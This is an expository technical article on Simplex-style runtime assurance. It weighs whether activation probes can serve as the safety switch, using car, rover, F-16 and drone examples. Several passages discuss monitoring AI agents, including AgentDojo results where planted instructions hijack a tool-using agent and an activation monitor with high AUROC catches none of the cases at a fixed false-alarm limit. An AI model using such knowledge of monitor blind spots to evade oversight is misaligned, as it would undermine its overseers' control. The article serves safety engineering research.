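# Activation monitors as the safety switch in Simplex-style runtime assurance

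## Simplex systems and activation monitors: the background

Runtime assurance keeps a system safe during operation by checking an untrusted controller and overriding it when needed. The classic design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts. The untrusted controller does the main job, usually very well, but nobody has proved it safe; it may be a neural network, a large body of flight software or a human. The fallback is a simpler controller, sometimes just "brake hard", that takes over in an emergency. The monitor decides at each step whether the untrusted controller may act.

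An activation monitor, a newer device from neural network research, computes its alarm from the numbers inside a network while the network runs. Researchers now propose such monitors for robots and for language-model agents, programs that let a language model take actions such as running code or making purchases. Whether one could serve as the monitor in a Simplex system depends on what that role has required so far.

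### Why the parts are separate

The split exists because simple components are much easier to prove correct than complex ones. Phan, Grosu and colleagues give the example of a small rover in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. A neural network steers it through a field of obstacles, and the fallback applies the maximum deceleration a. From speed v, the rover then needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 4 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres. The monitor compares this stopping distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle and switches to the fallback while there is still room to stop (the exact condition also has to account for the next time step). Checking the fallback and the monitor takes only school physics, and nobody has to check the neural network.

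Lui Sha pioneered the architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one, bubble sort, that has been proven correct. The fast program can rearrange the items in the list but cannot add, delete or alter them. A small verified checker then checks whether the output is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The final output is always correct, even if the programmer replaces the fast program with another one or with a person sorting by hand.

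In control, unlike in sorting, there may be no way to tell whether a single steering command is correct. Sha instead judges a command by the state it would put the system in. The monitor rejects any command that might lead to instability and lets the others through.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof gets no harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. They also caution that while runtime assurance should increase confidence in a system, a team still needs some confidence in the controller itself.

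### From factory upgrades to neural networks

Simplex began as a remedy for software that people were afraid to change. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a line manager who refused a process improvement that had already worked in a pilot plant, because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production. Redundant computers did not solve the problem, because they usually ran copies of the same software and took a majority vote on their outputs. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote cancels the improvement, but if they upgrade the majority and there is a bug, the whole system fails. Sha and his co-authors call this the upgrade paradox.

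Simplex instead gave the new software control and judged it by its effect on the plant, the physical system under control. In demonstrations, the team had a computer balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that topples unless something keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software as it ran, and reported that control could get better but not worse. Their rules for judging a controller covered its inputs, its outputs and the state of the plant. The team deliberately left out the controller's internal state so that programs with quite different internals could be considered for the same job.

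*Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented Simplex as a way to change control software while the system is running. The title of Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", became the idea's slogan. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, treats Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on the 747's long-used control laws. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

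Learned controllers fitted this scheme easily, since it didn't depend on how the untrusted part worked. Phan and colleagues put neural networks in charge of a rover and an artificial pancreas, kept the trusted parts, and added a way to retrain a network after a failure and give it back control. Later work extended the scheme to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-wrote, describes a design for cars called Perception Simplex. A neural network detects obstacles, and a conventional algorithm checks laser-scanner data for any the network missed and stops the car if it finds one. The algorithm is proven to detect any obstacle above a certain height, which depends on the obstacle's distance.

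*GURU* (2026) extends the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents doing engineering work, with a rules engine as the monitor and validated solvers as the fallback. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex as the runtime layer for robots and vehicles that use large pretrained models. They describe it as separating capability from authority, with the learned controller proposing actions and keeping its authority to act only while the safety conditions hold.

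### The F-16 ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a working example in which the untrusted controller is a fighter pilot. Thuloweit's Air Force news story, *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes how it works. Software continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from stored elevation data. As soon as the predicted path touches the profile, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity (5 g) until it is clear of the ground. In Simplex terms, the path prediction is the monitor and the roll-and-pull manoeuvre is the fallback.

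Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot, training in an F-16 over Arizona on 5 May 2016, lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed "two recover" as the student passed 12,500 feet, then 11,000 and, shouting, 9,000. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At its average rate of fall, the aircraft would have covered 3,000 feet in a little over three seconds. The student told Thuloweit that he woke to the word "recover", saw the ground and began to pull up, but the system had already activated.

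No part of this chain measured the pilot's condition. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page by the system's co-developer, lists the inputs as navigation, aircraft performance and digital terrain data. The system therefore protects a distracted or overloaded pilot in the same way as one who has passed out. The company credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, and cites Air Force statistics in which flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

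The designers worried at least as much about unnecessary alarms. Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements in order of precedence: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started the recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. Those flights led to the criterion that a recovery is not a nuisance if it begins with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said during development that a single false fly-up, a pull-up with no collision coming, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

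### Activations, probes and error rates

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a given property or outcome, such as whether the robot is about to fail. The simplest probes are linear. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) use a linear probe in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, φ(z) = w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. Their network is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The probe estimates how much of the task remains, and the monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind schedule.

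Suppose a made-up network has just three activations (real networks have thousands), with values 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 at some moment. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 and b = 0, the probe's score is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8. The robot then attempts nine tasks, and we record the highest score from each. The five successful tasks score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, and the four failures score 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. To turn these scores into alarms, someone has to choose a threshold, which trades missed failures against false alarms.

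| Alarm when the score exceeds | False-alarm rate | Missed-fault rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.5 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.9 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which the monitor raises an alarm. The missed-fault rate is the share of real faults that the monitor fails to flag in time, so an alarm after the robot has dropped the glass counts as a miss. The table assumes that every alarm was prompt. Which error matters more depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, where false alarms must be very rare, with lift doors, where failing to notice a person is the serious error and a needless alarm does little harm.

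Papers on probes mostly report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random unsafe case scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counted half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of an unsafe case and S⁻ that of a safe one. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The failed task that scored 0.4 beats three safe tasks and ties with one, which makes 3.5. The other three failures each beat four safe tasks and lose to the one at 0.9, which makes 12. The AUROC is therefore 15.5/20, or 0.775, where random scores would give 0.5. Bhardwaj and colleagues report 0.788 over six simulated tasks and 0.78 over six real ones, so the example is about as good as a published robot monitor.

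The AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, which limits what it can show about a safety switch. In the example, an operator who could not tolerate a single false alarm would have to use the bottom row of the table and would catch nothing, even though the AUROC is 0.775. Gao found the same problem with real data from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are used to try to hijack a tool-using agent, here one built on the small language model Qwen2.5-7B. One activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold set in advance for a 5% false-alarm limit, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. Each case combined ten attempts at the same task, which makes the limit stricter than it would be for single runs, but detecting none is still striking for a probe with such a high AUROC.

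### Reading the state or reading the controller

A classical monitor, such as the one in Auto GCAS, checks the state of the world against a model of how the system moves. An activation monitor reads the untrusted controller's activations and infers trouble from correlations learned on past runs. The equivalent in the F-16 would have been a sensor on the pilot's pulse, with a classifier trained on earlier blackouts. It might have raised the alarm before the nose dropped, but it might also have missed a conscious pilot with a normal pulse flying into a hillside.

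Monitoring activations could weaken the feature that made Simplex attractive, which is that safety does not rely on trusting the controller. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) prove a safety bound that holds however the untrusted controller behaves, even if someone replaces it partway through a run. They assume, among other things, that the monitor's verdict does not depend on fresh content from that controller, but activations are such content. Retraining the network also changes its activations, so a probe fitted to the old version may give meaningless readings on the new one.

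Another worry is that the trusted layer may share faults with the system it supervises. Bansal and colleagues note that safety certification standards bar the trusted layer from using unverifiable machine-learned information, because errors in that information can spread to it. They derive conditions for exceptions, such as a lane detector whose output does not depend on the obstacle detector under supervision. An activation monitor is not independent in this way, because it relies on the activations of the network it supervises. If that network mistakes a grey lorry for sky, its activations may well look like those for a clear road. Zheng and colleagues recommend that monitors work on meaningful system states "rather than opaque neural activations".

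People still want activation monitors, mainly because classical monitors need a state model that often does not exist. For a robot that acts directly on camera images, *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) notes that it is hard to define a state space, obtain a model of the dynamics and formally specify which states count as failure. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) adds that end-to-end image control skips state estimation, and that checking such a system offline would require a detailed model of its perception. Language-model agents are even less like the rover with its stopping distance, because there is no equation of motion for a negotiation or a software project. Systems built on such models usually have layered safety checks, but *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that they typically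 lack both certified operating regions and verified fallbacks with formal switching conditions.

Activations, by contrast, are available whenever the network runs, provided the operator has access to its internals. According to Gao, a probe reuses computation the model has already done, can act before a harmful action is complete, and may pick up features that a small text classifier would need far more data to find. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured their probe to be between 5 and 20,000 times faster than monitors that call a separate large model. Using a score to trigger a switch is also simple. In *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots, a score above the threshold either aborts the task or brings in a human to take over.

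Gao also proves that activations hold no information about the outcome that the network's inputs lack, because they are a fixed function of those inputs. For example, a pedestrian whom no camera captures will not show up in the activations. A probe can, however, extract information with little computation that would otherwise be hard to get.

Without a hand-written state model, there are still alternatives to monitoring activations. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) builds its safety filter on a state representation and dynamics learned from robot data. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) takes a similar approach for language-model agents, with a guardrail trained on the real outcomes of actions, such as collisions. The same guardrail can protect several different agents without access to their weights, which preserves some of the independence in the original Simplex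 design.

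## Working out when control must switch

The rover's rule, to brake while there is still room to stop, is a simple case of a general method for deriving the switching condition. The method starts from the fact that a safety violation can become unavoidable before it happens, so a monitor that switches only after a violation switches too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

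### The constraint set and the safe set

The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the safety rules at that moment. For the car, that means every state in which it has not reached the wall. The safe set is the part of the constraint set from which the fallback can keep the system within the rules from then on. A car that has not reached the wall but can no longer avoid it is in the constraint set but outside the safe set.

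A safe set needs a property that mathematicians call forward invariance: once the state is inside the set and the fallback is in control, the state never leaves. In symbols, where x(t) is the state at time t and C is the safe set,

x(t₀) ∈ C ⟹ x(t) ∈ C for all t ≥ t₀.

The safe set lies inside the constraint set, so the system violates no constraints as long as its state stays in the safe set. The monitor therefore has to switch control before the state leaves the safe set.

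Forward invariance depends on the fallback as well as the physics. If the car's brakes lose half their strength, its stopping distance doubles, so the safe set shrinks even though the wall is in the same place.

The rules can also include deadlines. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) simulate two connected water tanks. If the level in the second tank falls below 0.12 metres, the system has 30 time units to refill it to 0.3 metres. One of their untrusted controllers never adds water. The monitor leaves it in control until the last moment at which the fallback can still meet the deadline, then switches.

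### The car and the wall

Control engineers call the car's model a double integrator: the controller chooses the acceleration, which changes the speed, which changes the position. Suppose that the acceleration can be anything from −1 to 1 (in metres per second squared, say), that the car is at distance d from the wall and that it approaches at speed v. The fallback brakes as hard as it can, so the stopping distance, which was v²/(2a) for the rover, is v²/2 here. The state is safe when

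d ≥ v²/2.

A monitor that switched exactly at this boundary would have to act instantly. In practice, the untrusted controller may keep control for a further period Δ, and the worst it can do in that time is to accelerate at the full rate of 1. At the end of the period, the speed and distance are

v′ = v + Δ
d′ = d − vΔ − Δ²/2.

The fallback can still stop the car if d′ ≥ v′²/2, which means

d − vΔ − Δ²/2 ≥ v²/2 + vΔ + Δ²/2,

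and therefore

d ≥ v²/2 + 2vΔ + Δ².

The delay increases the distance the car needs to stop, because the car covers ground before it starts braking and then brakes from a higher speed. At a speed of 2, the car needs a distance of 2 with no delay, 2.41 with a delay of 0.1 and 7 with a delay of 1.

For any type of monitor, Δ has to cover everything between measuring the state and applying the brakes. Suppose an activation monitor needs a full second of activations before its score crosses the threshold. If the car is moving at a speed of 2 when that second begins, it has to be at least 7 from the wall at that moment. The operator can't work out the distance to the wall from the score alone.

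The monitor can be less strict if it sees each command before the command takes effect. Hobbs and colleagues give an algorithm for this. The monitor calculates the state that the proposed command would lead to after one period, lets the command through if that state is in the safe set, and otherwise applies the fallback. If the car proposes to hold an acceleration u for the period Δ, the same algebra as before gives

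d ≥ v²/2 + (1 + u)(vΔ + uΔ²/2).

At a speed of 2 with Δ = 1, full acceleration still requires a distance of 7, but coasting requires only 4 and full braking only 2. Phan and colleagues note that if the model cannot predict the next state exactly, the monitor can compute every state the system might reach within one period and check that all are safe.

Another option is a fixed buffer. Hobbs and colleagues describe the safe set with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. For the approaching car, h = 2d − v². The fallback should engage when h(x) ≤ ε, where ε is the size of the buffer. Equation 23 in their paper reverses this inequality, so as printed the fallback would engage well inside the safe set and disengage near the boundary. The next equation, for monitors that simulate the fallback, has the same error, but the paper's pseudocode is correct. A fixed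 buffer large enough for fast driving interferes needlessly with slow driving. With Δ = 0.1, the car needs ε = 0.82 at a speed of 2 but only 0.22 at a speed of 0.5.

All of this assumes the car moves as the model predicts. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how much this matters for a delivery robot that has to stay within one metre of its path. Their monitor decides every 50 milliseconds, so in theory it needs to look only 50 milliseconds ahead. They ran 4,000 simulations with the equations they had used to compute the safe set, reversing the controller's steering for three seconds in each, and the robot always stayed within the limit. When they injected faults on the real robot with the same look-ahead, it strayed by 5.4 to 11.4 metres, depending on the set-up.

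The robot stayed within a metre in every set-up only when the team extended the look-ahead to 750 milliseconds, fifteen times what the theory required. The team's model left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration. They found the longer look-ahead by trial and error, so the safety proof does not cover it. A classical monitor can therefore fail badly too, but the error here was in a model the team could inspect and improve.

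### Computing the safe set or simulating the fallback

School algebra is enough to work out the car's safe set, but for most systems the safe set is harder to compute. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between explicit methods, which compute the safe set in advance, and implicit methods, which simulate the fallback while the system runs.

A common explicit method uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling while the fallback is in control. The state therefore cannot leave a region where the function is below a given level, so that region is forward invariant. Engineers look for the largest such region that fits inside the constraint set. The monitor then only checks whether the state is in that region, which takes very little computing. However, the function determines the region's shape, often an ellipse, and the system may well be recoverable far outside it. Finding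 the region can also become intractable for systems with many variables.

With an implicit method, the monitor simulates the fallback from the state that the proposed command would lead to. It accepts the command if the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a backup set, a small region where the system can remain safely forever. This might be standing still for a car, circling at a safe height for an aeroplane, or following a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The simulation must be long enough for the system to reach the backup set. Our car takes two seconds to stop from a speed of 2, so a monitor that simulated only one second would reject every command at that speed, even with a mile of empty road ahead.

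Simulation is easier to adapt, since engineers can add a new obstacle without recomputing the whole safe set. But small model errors grow as the simulated path gets longer, and the monitor checks the path only at separate instants, so it could miss a brief violation between them. For the car, Hobbs and colleagues found that the two methods behaved almost identically.

Designers can also combine the methods, since a larger precomputed set means a shorter simulation. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) describes such a combination for an inverted pendulum. The monitor could verify a region over twice as large as with an earlier method, and the calculation could run on small embedded processors.

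### Black-Box Simplex

Engineers usually have to prove in advance that the fallback works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. The fallback may be a neural network or an optimiser that sometimes fails, because the monitor checks each of the fallback's plans before relying on it and always stores one that has passed.

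A plan here is a list of commands. It is permanently safe if the system breaks no rule while it carries out the list and then repeats the last command for ever, whatever disturbances the model allows. At each time step, the following happens:

1. The untrusted controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback writes a plan that starts with this command and continues with an escape.
3. The monitor tests the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the one in store. Otherwise the old plan stays.
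4. The monitor sends out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it from the list, unless it is the only one left.
5. The system moves to its next state.

Suppose our car makes one decision per second. It is moving at a speed of 2 and is 7.5 from the wall when the untrusted controller proposes full acceleration. The fallback produces the plan +1, −1, −1, −1, 0. Under this plan, the car would speed up to 3, brake to a halt 0.5 short of the wall and stay there. The monitor accepts the plan and the car accelerates.

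The car is now moving at 3 and is 5 from the wall, with the commands −1, −1, −1, 0 stored. The untrusted controller proposes full acceleration again. The car would then be moving at 4 and 1.5 from the wall, but it would need 8 to stop. No safe plan can start with that command, so the monitor rejects any continuation the fallback suggests and sends the stored −1.

The safety theorem assumes that the system starts with a permanently safe plan in store and that the monitor is correct, meaning it accepts only permanently safe plans. Under these assumptions, the system never breaks a rule, whatever the untrusted controller and the fallback do.

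The proof is by induction on the time steps. Suppose the stored plan is permanently safe at the start of a step. The monitor can replace it only with another permanently safe plan. After the system carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The stored plan is therefore permanently safe at the start of the next step, and at every later step.

A monitor that rejected every new plan would satisfy this theorem, but the untrusted controller would never get to do anything. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. It says that the untrusted controller's own command goes through at every step, provided that:

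- each of its commands leads to a state from which a permanently safe plan exists;
- the fallback always finds a permanently safe plan starting with that command if there is one;
- the monitor accepts every plan that is permanently safe.

If one of these premises fails, the system may lose performance but it stays safe. A poor fallback, for example, makes the monitor interrupt good commands. A slow test doesn't compromise safety, because the monitor can abandon it and continue with the stored plan. Extra rejections are also safe, so a designer could let an activation alarm veto plans that the verified test would accept. But the proof would no longer hold if a plan that had not passed the test could be approved because the activation monitor raised no alarm.

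Both theorems still depend on an accurate model of the system and on knowing its current state. If the sensors fail, the fallback needs a recovery set that does not rely on them. Black-Box Simplex removes the need to trust either controller but relies more on the model.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16s. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a large circle, and the untrusted controller steers each one straight across, so they would all meet in the middle. The fallback consists of neural networks that compress the advice tables of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system had covered encounters between only two aircraft. In the first stored plan, all the aircraft fly in clockwise circles forever.

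The monitor accepts a new plan only if the aircraft stay at least 1,500 feet apart and within their flight limits. At the end of the plan, they must also be flying nearly level and have been moving apart for several seconds, so that they will not meet later if they keep flying straight. The team compared this design with the original system, in which the neural networks overrule the untrusted controller without any further check.

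| Aircraft | Closest approach, original system | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With three aircraft, the original system violated even the 500-foot separation limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, it was safe but sent the aircraft on much wider detours than necessary. With fifteen, Black-Box Simplex produced a traffic pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

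Speed is a weak point of the demonstration. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. If the monitor simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, a one-minute look-ahead would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers choose a new command every two seconds. Faster code or parallel processors might make the simulation fast enough. Otherwise the aircraft would stay safe but spend much of their time following old escape plans.

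### Giving control back

According to Phan and colleagues, in the original Simplex designs, a controller that triggered a switch stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. This is a serious drawback for a robot that has to finish a job, since one bad command is enough to disable the controller.

The opposite extreme is an unlatched monitor, which returns control as soon as the switching condition no longer holds. This can cause chatter, or rapid switching back and forth. For example, suppose our car starts at rest, 1.75 from the wall, with a controller that always demands full acceleration and a monitor that decides every 0.1 seconds. The car accelerates for 1.3 seconds and then brakes for 1.1 seconds. By then it is so slow that another 0.1 seconds of acceleration is safe, so the controller accelerates it for one step, after which it has to brake again. Maderbacher and colleagues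 saw rapid switching in their water tanks when the untrusted controller kept filling them and the fallback kept closing the valve at the last moment. The tanks never overflowed, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that chatter can wear out actuators and make a ride unpleasant.

A latched monitor leaves the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met. The condition may be a fixed time, a particular state or a decision by a human operator. Auto GCAS, for example, continues its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a course that clears the ground.

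Many release conditions use hysteresis, which means that returning control requires more than the absence of an alarm. When the rover of Phan and colleagues travels at its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the fallback takes over if the next command would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of the nearest obstacle. The untrusted controller gets control back only when that obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover needs five time steps at top speed to cover the extra 0.4 metres, which rules out another alarm for at least four steps. In the same team's artificial pancreas, which doses insulin, the monitor instead simulates ten time steps with the neural network in control and returns control to the network if the simulation triggers no alarm.

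Other designs measure the margin differently. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) mainly requires that the safety margin h(x) would last at least m more steps at its current rate of change. Using a worst-case rate would guarantee those m steps but might keep the fallback in control longer than necessary. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) require both a safe predicted state and a minimum dwell time under the fallback. Their 2026 design replaces the timer with a test of whether the robot is back in a small region around its path. Shrinking that region by up to 20% to add hysteresis made no systematic difference to how well the robot followed its path.

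Phan and colleagues stress that the choice of return rule does not affect safety. The monitor checks the first command after the return like any other, so the worst result of returning too early is another switch. This argument requires a monitor that catches every dangerous command. If an activation monitor misses some faults, each return of control is another chance to miss one, so the return rule does affect safety. A low score while the fallback is driving is also weak evidence that control can safely return, because the fallback may have taken the robot somewhere easy.

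### Retraining before the return

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the network while the fallback is in control, so that the network is less likely to repeat its mistake when it gets control back. During this time the network keeps proposing commands, but the system does not carry them out. A simulator works out what state each command would have led to, and the training algorithm penalizes the network heavily if the fallback could not have recovered from that state.

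The rover started from 10,000 random positions, and the monitor switched to the fallback in 456 of these runs. The fallback was in control for 70,974 time steps in total, and each step provided one update to the network. The team then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions.

| | Before retraining | After about 71,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that triggered the switching condition | 100 | 8 |
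| Runs that reached the target | 865 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations where the network had just failed. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the figures are for a rover in a familiar obstacle layout.

The artificial pancreas improved even faster. The team had deliberately under-trained its network, and 250 of the first 400 runs triggered a switch, but none of the remaining 9,600 did.

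The classical design works well with retraining because its switching condition depends only on the state and the proposed command, so the same test was valid before and after every update. If the monitor had been an activation probe, any of the updates could have invalidated it.

### Enlarging the safe set while the system runs

A cautious safe set causes false alarms, in which the monitor interrupts commands from which the fallback could have recovered. Engineers can reduce these in a classical monitor without missing more faults, by proving that more states are safe and adding them to the set. Raising a probe's threshold also reduces false alarms, but the probe then misses more faults.

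Jäger and colleagues' 2026 design takes account of the road ahead when deciding whether control must switch. Before deployment, they compute a separate safe set for each range of path curvature, from sharp left bends to sharp right bends, because a single set valid for every possible bend would have to be small. While the robot drives, the monitor looks up only the bends on the next stretch and uses the states that are safe for all of them. The offline computation took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback, but a decision on the robot took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst.

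The team then had a neural network, trained on human driving, steer the robot around an outdoor course. In three runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres from its path, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. However, the larger safe set relies on an accurate estimate of the bends ahead. Averaging over a longer stretch of path filters out noise, but it can hide a sharp corner and cause the monitor to miss a real danger.

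Maderbacher and colleagues let the safe set grow in response to the untrusted controller's commands. When a command would take the system outside the set, the monitor tries to prove that the fallback could keep the system safe from there. The proof succeeds if every possible path leads back into the old safe set or stays forever within a new region that contains no violations. The monitor then adds the new states to the set and lets the command through. If the proof fails, a repair procedure searches for a patch, a short sequence of actions that would bring the system back into the safe set, and adds it to the fallback. The researchers prove that neither expanding the set nor patching the fallback can make the safe set unsafe.

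The method was tested on simulated racing cars at the Spielberg and Silverstone circuits. The first lap required many proofs, but the number soon settled at about 40 per lap as the safe set came to fit the controller's usual line. Each proof covers a small box of states around the current one so that the result can be reused. In one experiment, a box four times as wide cut the number of extensions to the safe set from 2,945 to 803 over 7.5 laps, but the fallback had to take over 268 times instead of 123 because larger boxes are harder to prove safe.

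On a desktop computer, the initial safe set took about 20 minutes to compute, an extension less than a second, and an ordinary switching test about 10 milliseconds. Even a second is a long time on a racetrack, so if the vehicle's computer is too slow, the monitor can switch to the fallback, finish the proof in the background and use the result the next time the situation comes up. Repairs take longer still. Ten simulated laps with repairs took 4 hours for Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone, so Maderbacher and colleagues recommend doing repairs in a simulator before the car is driven on the track.

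## Choosing a fallback that is safe whenever the alarm fires

A classical monitor switches before the state leaves the safe set, so the fallback always starts from a state it can handle. An activation alarm fires when the controller's activations look wrong, which can happen on an empty road or a metre from a wall, so the fallback may start too late to work. Because the alarm can in practice fire at any time, the fallback is sure to work only if something other than the alarm always keeps the system inside the safe set.

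### Backup sets

The fallback has to end in a backup set, such as a stopped car, an aeroplane on a loiter circle or a spacecraft in a safe orbit. A stopped car needs only its brakes, but it has to stop where other traffic can avoid it, which rules out a level crossing. An aeroplane can't stop, so it circles at a constant height, clear of the ground and other aircraft. It has to keep steering, and because it burns fuel, someone must eventually land it. A spacecraft can coast with its engines off if its orbit stays clear of its neighbours.

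The system must also be able to reach the backup set without breaking a rule on the way, which a car already too close to the wall can't do. A weak fallback can do this from fewer states, and *Human-AI Safety* (2024) notes that it forces the safety system to intervene often.

### Recovery sets

When an activation alarm fires, the network that estimates a robot's position may be unreliable. A fallback that needs this estimate could then fail at the same time as the controller it replaces. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) addresses this by requiring a fallback that uses only the sensors that still work.

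Let x be the state, w a disturbance such as wind, and y = g(x) the measurements that survive the failure. A recovery policy π chooses a command from y alone, and the function f gives the next state. A set R of safe states is a recovery set if

f(x, π(y), w) ∈ R for every x in R and every allowed w.

This is the forward invariance of the previous section, with the added restriction that the fallback may use only y. A drone sitting in a field with its motors off satisfies this condition, since it isn't moving and needs no obstacle detector. A loiter circle may not satisfy it, because if the aircraft relied on a camera for its position, wind could carry the circle towards a hillside without anything on board detecting the drift.

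### Two drones that lose their sight

Sinha and his co-authors use model predictive control, in which a computer plans several steps ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. At every step, their version makes a normal plan for the task and a fallback plan that uses only the sensors that still work. The fallback plan must reach a recovery set within a fixed number of steps for any wind within the allowed range.

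Both plans must begin with the same command so that, if the alarm fires one step later, the drone has already carried out the first step of the fallback plan and the rest is still valid. If the normal plan began differently, the drone would be somewhere the fallback plan does not cover. Black-Box Simplex stores a checked plan for the same reason, but its monitor rejects commands that leave no escape, whereas here the planner changes the normal route so that an escape exists.

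The team tested this on a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions and chooses a command every 0.15 seconds. Internal sensors measure its tilt and velocity. A camera system gives the drone's position to within a 10-centimetre box, but returns random positions after it fails. The simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the fallback.

In one simulation, the drone uses a camera to land. Its recovery policy is to stay level and fly gently upward, which requires no knowledge of position, and the recovery set contains the states high enough for this to work. The planner therefore descends only in ways that leave the drone able to climb away. When the camera fails, the drone aborts the landing and climbs. With a comparison planner that did not account for camera failure, the drone crashed.

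The other drone has to reach a point in the air while staying inside a box. Once it is blind, its only recovery is to land, because climbing away would eventually take it out of the box. A road where it may not land lies between it and the goal, so the ground on the near side and the ground on the far side form two separate recovery sets. The drone keeps a landing on the near side within reach, slows down, and crosses only once it has a plan that would land it safely on the far side.

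The comparison planner had a fallback, but it followed its normal route and looked for a landing spot only after the camera had failed. By then none was within reach, and the aircraft came down on the road. Good planning after the alarm could not have prevented this, because the mistake was flying over the road without a landing spot within reach.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone stays within its limits if it starts with a valid fallback plan and its position error is tolerable at every step before the alarm. A missed fault breaks that condition. The statistical half of the paper bounds how often this happens and tests the alarm on a taxiing aircraft. The designer also has to choose how much error to tolerate. A higher limit requires the drone to fly more cautiously all the time, while a lower one makes it land in fields more often. The method accepts any anomaly score, so an activation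 monitor could supply it.

### Halting an agent or refusing one action

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes a language-model agent's context from the state of the world. An operator can always rewind the context by deleting its latest part, but whether the world can be restored to its earlier state depends on what the agent did.

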